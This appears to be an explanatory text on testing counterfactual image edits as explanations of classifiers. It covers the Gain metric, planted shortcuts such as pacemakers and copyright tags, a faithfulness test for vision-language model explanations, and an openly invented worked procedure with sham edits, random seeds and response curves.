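The pseudo-oracle detected the deformation in 98.0% of MACAW's images and 83.9% of HVAE's. Comparison with the correct images ranked HVAE higher. Its effectiveness was mostly close to 1, while MACAW's varied more, and MACAW also changed more of the rest of the brain. The oracle detected the deformation in all the correct images, so it wasn't simply a bad classifier. MACAW's unwanted changes didn't count against it because the oracle's only task was to detect the deformation. It's less clear why the oracle missed the deformation in some of HVAE's nearly perfect edits.

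### Gain: training on the edits

In the DiDAE paper, Bender and colleagues score edits on six criteria. Two count the flips that carry over to an imitation of the classifier, one as a share of all photographs and the other as a share of the flips. Three use another network to measure how diverse the edits are, how few features they change and whether they favour the feature the classifier relies on most, and the sixth is speed.

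They argue that none of the six criteria can detect a meaningless edit that transfers between models. A universal adversarial pattern, which fools every classifier trained on the same data, would flip the outputs of both the classifier and its imitation. If it also affected the third network, it could score well on the remaining criteria.

The portrait results suggest that this problem occurs in practice. SCE, an earlier method with the same lead author, flipped both networks' predictions for 96.5% of the portraits, compared with 58.9% for DiDAE. But in 16 portraits drawn at random, SCE often painted masks and textures over the faces, while DiDAE changed the person's hair colour or sex. The judgement that SCE's changes are meaningless comes from looking at those 16 portraits.

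Bender and colleagues therefore give most weight to Gain, which measures whether training on the edits makes a classifier more accurate. It requires a classifier that has learned a shortcut, such as the "blond hair" classifier that relied partly on the person's sex. A teacher, who can be a person or an unbiased classifier, looks at the edits that flipped the decision. If an edit changed the hair colour, the teacher discards it. If it changed only the person's sex, the edited portrait goes into the training data with its original label, "blond". After further training, they test the classifier on real photographs with equal numbers of blond and non-blond men and women:

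Gain = 100 · (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

For example, a classifier that distinguished crocodiles from lizards partly by the surroundings improved from 57% to 64% accuracy. This removed 7 of the 43 percentage points of error, for a Gain of 16.3.

Training on a blond man labelled "blond" teaches the classifier that sex doesn't determine hair colour, whereas training on an adversarial pattern with the same label teaches it only to ignore that pattern, which real photographs don't contain. On the portraits, DiDAE had a higher Gain than SCE (35.5 versus 23.4), although SCE ranked higher by flips. DiDAE's Gain is an average of four runs, while SCE was so slow that it was run only once.

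Bender and colleagues call Gain coarse and dependent on the teacher. In one run, DiDAE's Gain on the portraits was 32.7 when the teacher judged every edit and 20.9 when it judged whole groups of edits at once. Gain can also vary widely between runs. For ACE on artificial images of squares, it averaged 38.8 over four runs, with a standard deviation of 38.8. Gain is also small when a classifier already uses the right features, because the teacher discards every edit that correctly shows them. A high Gain is good evidence that a method finds shortcuts, but it doesn't show that a particular picture is an explanation.

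### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can check an explanation against a known answer if they plant the shortcut themselves. Hvilshøj and colleagues used handwritten digits with random labels, where only a coloured mark in the top left corner indicates the label. A faithful edit should move the mark and leave the digit unchanged. The generative method did this and changed every one of the classifier's decisions. The gradient method changed 68% of them and also altered the digits.

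In their 2025 paper on SCE, Bender and colleagues added a small copyright tag to portraits so that it mostly appeared with a smile. They trained a smile classifier on these portraits and applied four methods to it.

| Method | Flip rate | Flips that carried over to an imitation of the classifier | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 3.0 |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.3 |
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 37.8 |
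| SCE | 94.0% | 100% | 69.6 |

DiME had the second-highest flip rate and the lowest Gain. Nearly nine in ten of its flips failed to carry over, so most of them probably exploited that one network's weights. SCE has an advantage in the middle column because it searches with the gradient of one imitation of the classifier and the check uses another. Gain doesn't favor SCE in this way, since it depends on accuracy on portraits without the planted correlation.

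In this table, FastDiME performs poorly when used to search for any edit that flips the decision, but *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* also uses it to test a suspected shortcut. A separate pacemaker detector guides an edit that adds or removes a pacemaker. The tester then measures how much the edit changes the output of the heart classifier, which plays no part in the editing.

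To check the method, its developers trained each classifier on three versions of the data. In the first, all patients with the disease had the shortcut and none of the others did. In the second, 75% of patients with the disease and 25% of the others had it. In the third, half of each group had it. The table shows the average absolute change in the classifier's output when FastDiME added or removed the shortcut.

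| Shortcut | Classifier's task | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | Enlarged heart | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Chest drain | Pneumothorax | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Ruler marks | Malignant skin lesion | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Smile | Age | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The change grows with the planted bias in all four cases. Tests on real images confirm that the most biased heart classifier had learned the shortcut. Its AUROC was 0.98 on data with the same bias and 0.58 on balanced data. AUROC is the chance that the classifier scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

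However, even with balanced data, a pacemaker edit moved the output by 0.12, although the classifier had no reason to associate pacemakers with enlarged hearts. Artifacts or accidental changes to the heart itself could account for this. A tester who measured 0.15 for a classifier with unknown training data couldn't tell whether it had a moderate bias or none.

As with Dash and colleagues' portraits, the direction of the change is more informative than its size. In the most biased classifier, removing a pacemaker lowered the output by an average of 0.40 and adding one raised it by 0.26. In the balanced classifier, the average changes were only 0.01 and 0.02, because the shifts of 0.12 in individual images mostly cancelled out. At 75%, removal lowered the output by 0.14, which distinguishes that classifier from the balanced one much better than the sizes of their shifts do (0.15 and 0.12).

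Planted shortcuts tend to be obvious, so success with them doesn't guarantee that a method will find a subtle one. DiDAE was tested on a harder search, for a planted correlation between fireboats and water jets, and ranked the jet first among 6,144 possible directions. It counted only edits that flipped the real classifier's prediction and that, when encoded again, showed a change in the intended direction. Another direction had the second most predicted flips, 309, but only 4 of them passed this check.

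### Checking the edit itself

All these tests evaluate a method over many images. In a feature test, one can also check each edit before running the classifier. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, from September 2026, does this for vision-language models. A model answers a question about a picture and explains its answer. An editor then changes something the explanation mentions, and the model answers again. In one example, a model identified a racket and cited its strings as the reason. The editor replaced the strings with a solid surface, but the model gave the same answer and still mentioned the strings.

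Before the second question, every edit has to pass an automatic check:

1. A detector and a segmentation model outline the target object and widen the outline slightly. They use the original picture, or the edited one if the edit adds an object.
2. The software aligns the edited picture with the original.
3. It marks each pixel whose colour, edges or local structure changed noticeably.
4. The edit passes if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline changed and less than 30% of those outside it.

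If an edit fails, the editor gets one more attempt, which rescues about 20% of the failures. The study leaves out the rest.

The limits allow large changes outside the object. If its outline covers a tenth of the picture, an edit can pass when the changed pixels inside the outline make up just over 1% of the picture and those outside make up almost 27%. That may be acceptable for testing whether a model still mentions strings that have disappeared. To measure a classifier's score, a tester would need a much stricter limit outside the object. Even then, changes too small for a pixel to be marked could affect the score.

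The study made at most two edits for each of 300 pictures. A model succeeded on an edit only if its new answer and new explanation both fitted the edited picture. The answer didn't have to change if the remaining evidence supported it. Of the six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with 0.60, and the others scored between 0.44 and 0.57. These models are no longer current, so newer ones may do better.

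Using a second editor changed Gemini's score by only 0.01. Replacing the language model that chose the edits and judged the answers lowered the score from about 0.60 to 0.54. Over five complete runs, the score averaged 0.58 with a standard deviation of 0.04. Two people also judged 128 of the edits. The automatic check agreed with one of them in 90% of cases and with the other in 95%, while the two people agreed with each other in 87%. The study treats a failure as evidence that the explanation doesn't match what the model uses, but a pass only means that this test found no inconsistency.

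### A test procedure

The following case and its numbers are invented. A tester suspects that the blue patch on a jay's wing matters to a classifier, so they draw a mask around the patch in a photograph and have an inpainting model repaint it brown several times. Before looking at any scores, the tester fixes the number of runs and decides to discard edits only because of how the pictures look. The classifier gives the original photograph a probability of 0.84 for "jay" and the edited versions an average of 0.52, a drop of 0.32.

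In a reconstruction control, the tester runs the photograph through the same process without asking for a change, and the probability is 0.80. Encoding and decoding therefore account for 0.04 of the drop. Melistas and colleagues repeat this step several times on its own output, which shows how the losses build up.

**Sham edit.** The tester has the model repaint the patch in its original blue, with the same mask and starting noise. The probability is 0.71. This gives

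0.84 − 0.52 = 0.04 (reconstruction) + 0.09 (repainting) + 0.19 (brown instead of blue)

The sham edit has to actually repaint the region. An editor told to "make the blue patch blue" may return the picture almost untouched, and the effects of repainting would then be mistaken for effects of the colour change. Starting the masked region from the same high noise level in both the sham edit and the colour edit prevents this.

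**Several random seeds.** Both 0.52 and 0.71 are averages over ten runs with different random numbers. The standard deviations are 0.06 and 0.05, so the uncertainty of the difference is

√(0.06²/10 + 0.05²/10) ≈ 0.025

which is small compared with 0.19. With a single run of each edit, the typical error would have been 0.08.

With a second editor, trained on different data, the classifier's output is 0.77 for the sham edit and 0.63 for the brown patch. This difference of 0.14 is in the same direction as the first editor's, but not exactly the same size. If it had been close to zero, the first editor's difference would probably have come from something peculiar to that editor.

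To get a response curve, the tester uses the first editor to repaint the patch in three shades between blue and brown. From blue to brown, the probabilities are 0.71, 0.68, 0.63, 0.57 and 0.52. One would expect this steady fall if the colour matters. A sudden drop to 0.52 at the smallest change of shade would suggest that the editor changes something else whenever it is told to change the colour.

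To check whether the edits change the bird's label, ten people view the sham and brown edits in random order, without knowing which is which. They name the bird and list any differences from the original photograph. Nearly all still say "jay", so the lower probability isn't a correct response to a different bird. But they notice that three of the ten brown edits also removed the fine black bars across the patch. Without those three edits and the matching sham edits, the difference shrinks from 0.19 to 0.17.

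| Step | Artifact it rules out | Artifact that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction control | Detail lost in encoding and decoding | Seams and smearing that appear only in an edit |
| Sham edit | Seams and texture changes from repainting the region | A second feature that changes only with the new colour |
| Several seeds | Accidents of a single run | Any artifact that recurs in every run |
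| Second editor | Traces peculiar to one editor | A correlation that both editors learned |
| Response curve | A change that appears at full size at the faintest shade | An artifact that grows along with the colour |
| Human label check | A changed right answer and visible side effects | Changes too faint for people to see |

The six steps leave one other explanation open. The classifier may be reacting to an unfamiliar picture rather than to the missing blue, because a brown patch is unusual on a jay. To check this, the tester can repaint an equally large area of the bird's back in an equally unusual colour. If that also lowers the probability by about 0.17, there is no evidence that the wing patch plays a special role.
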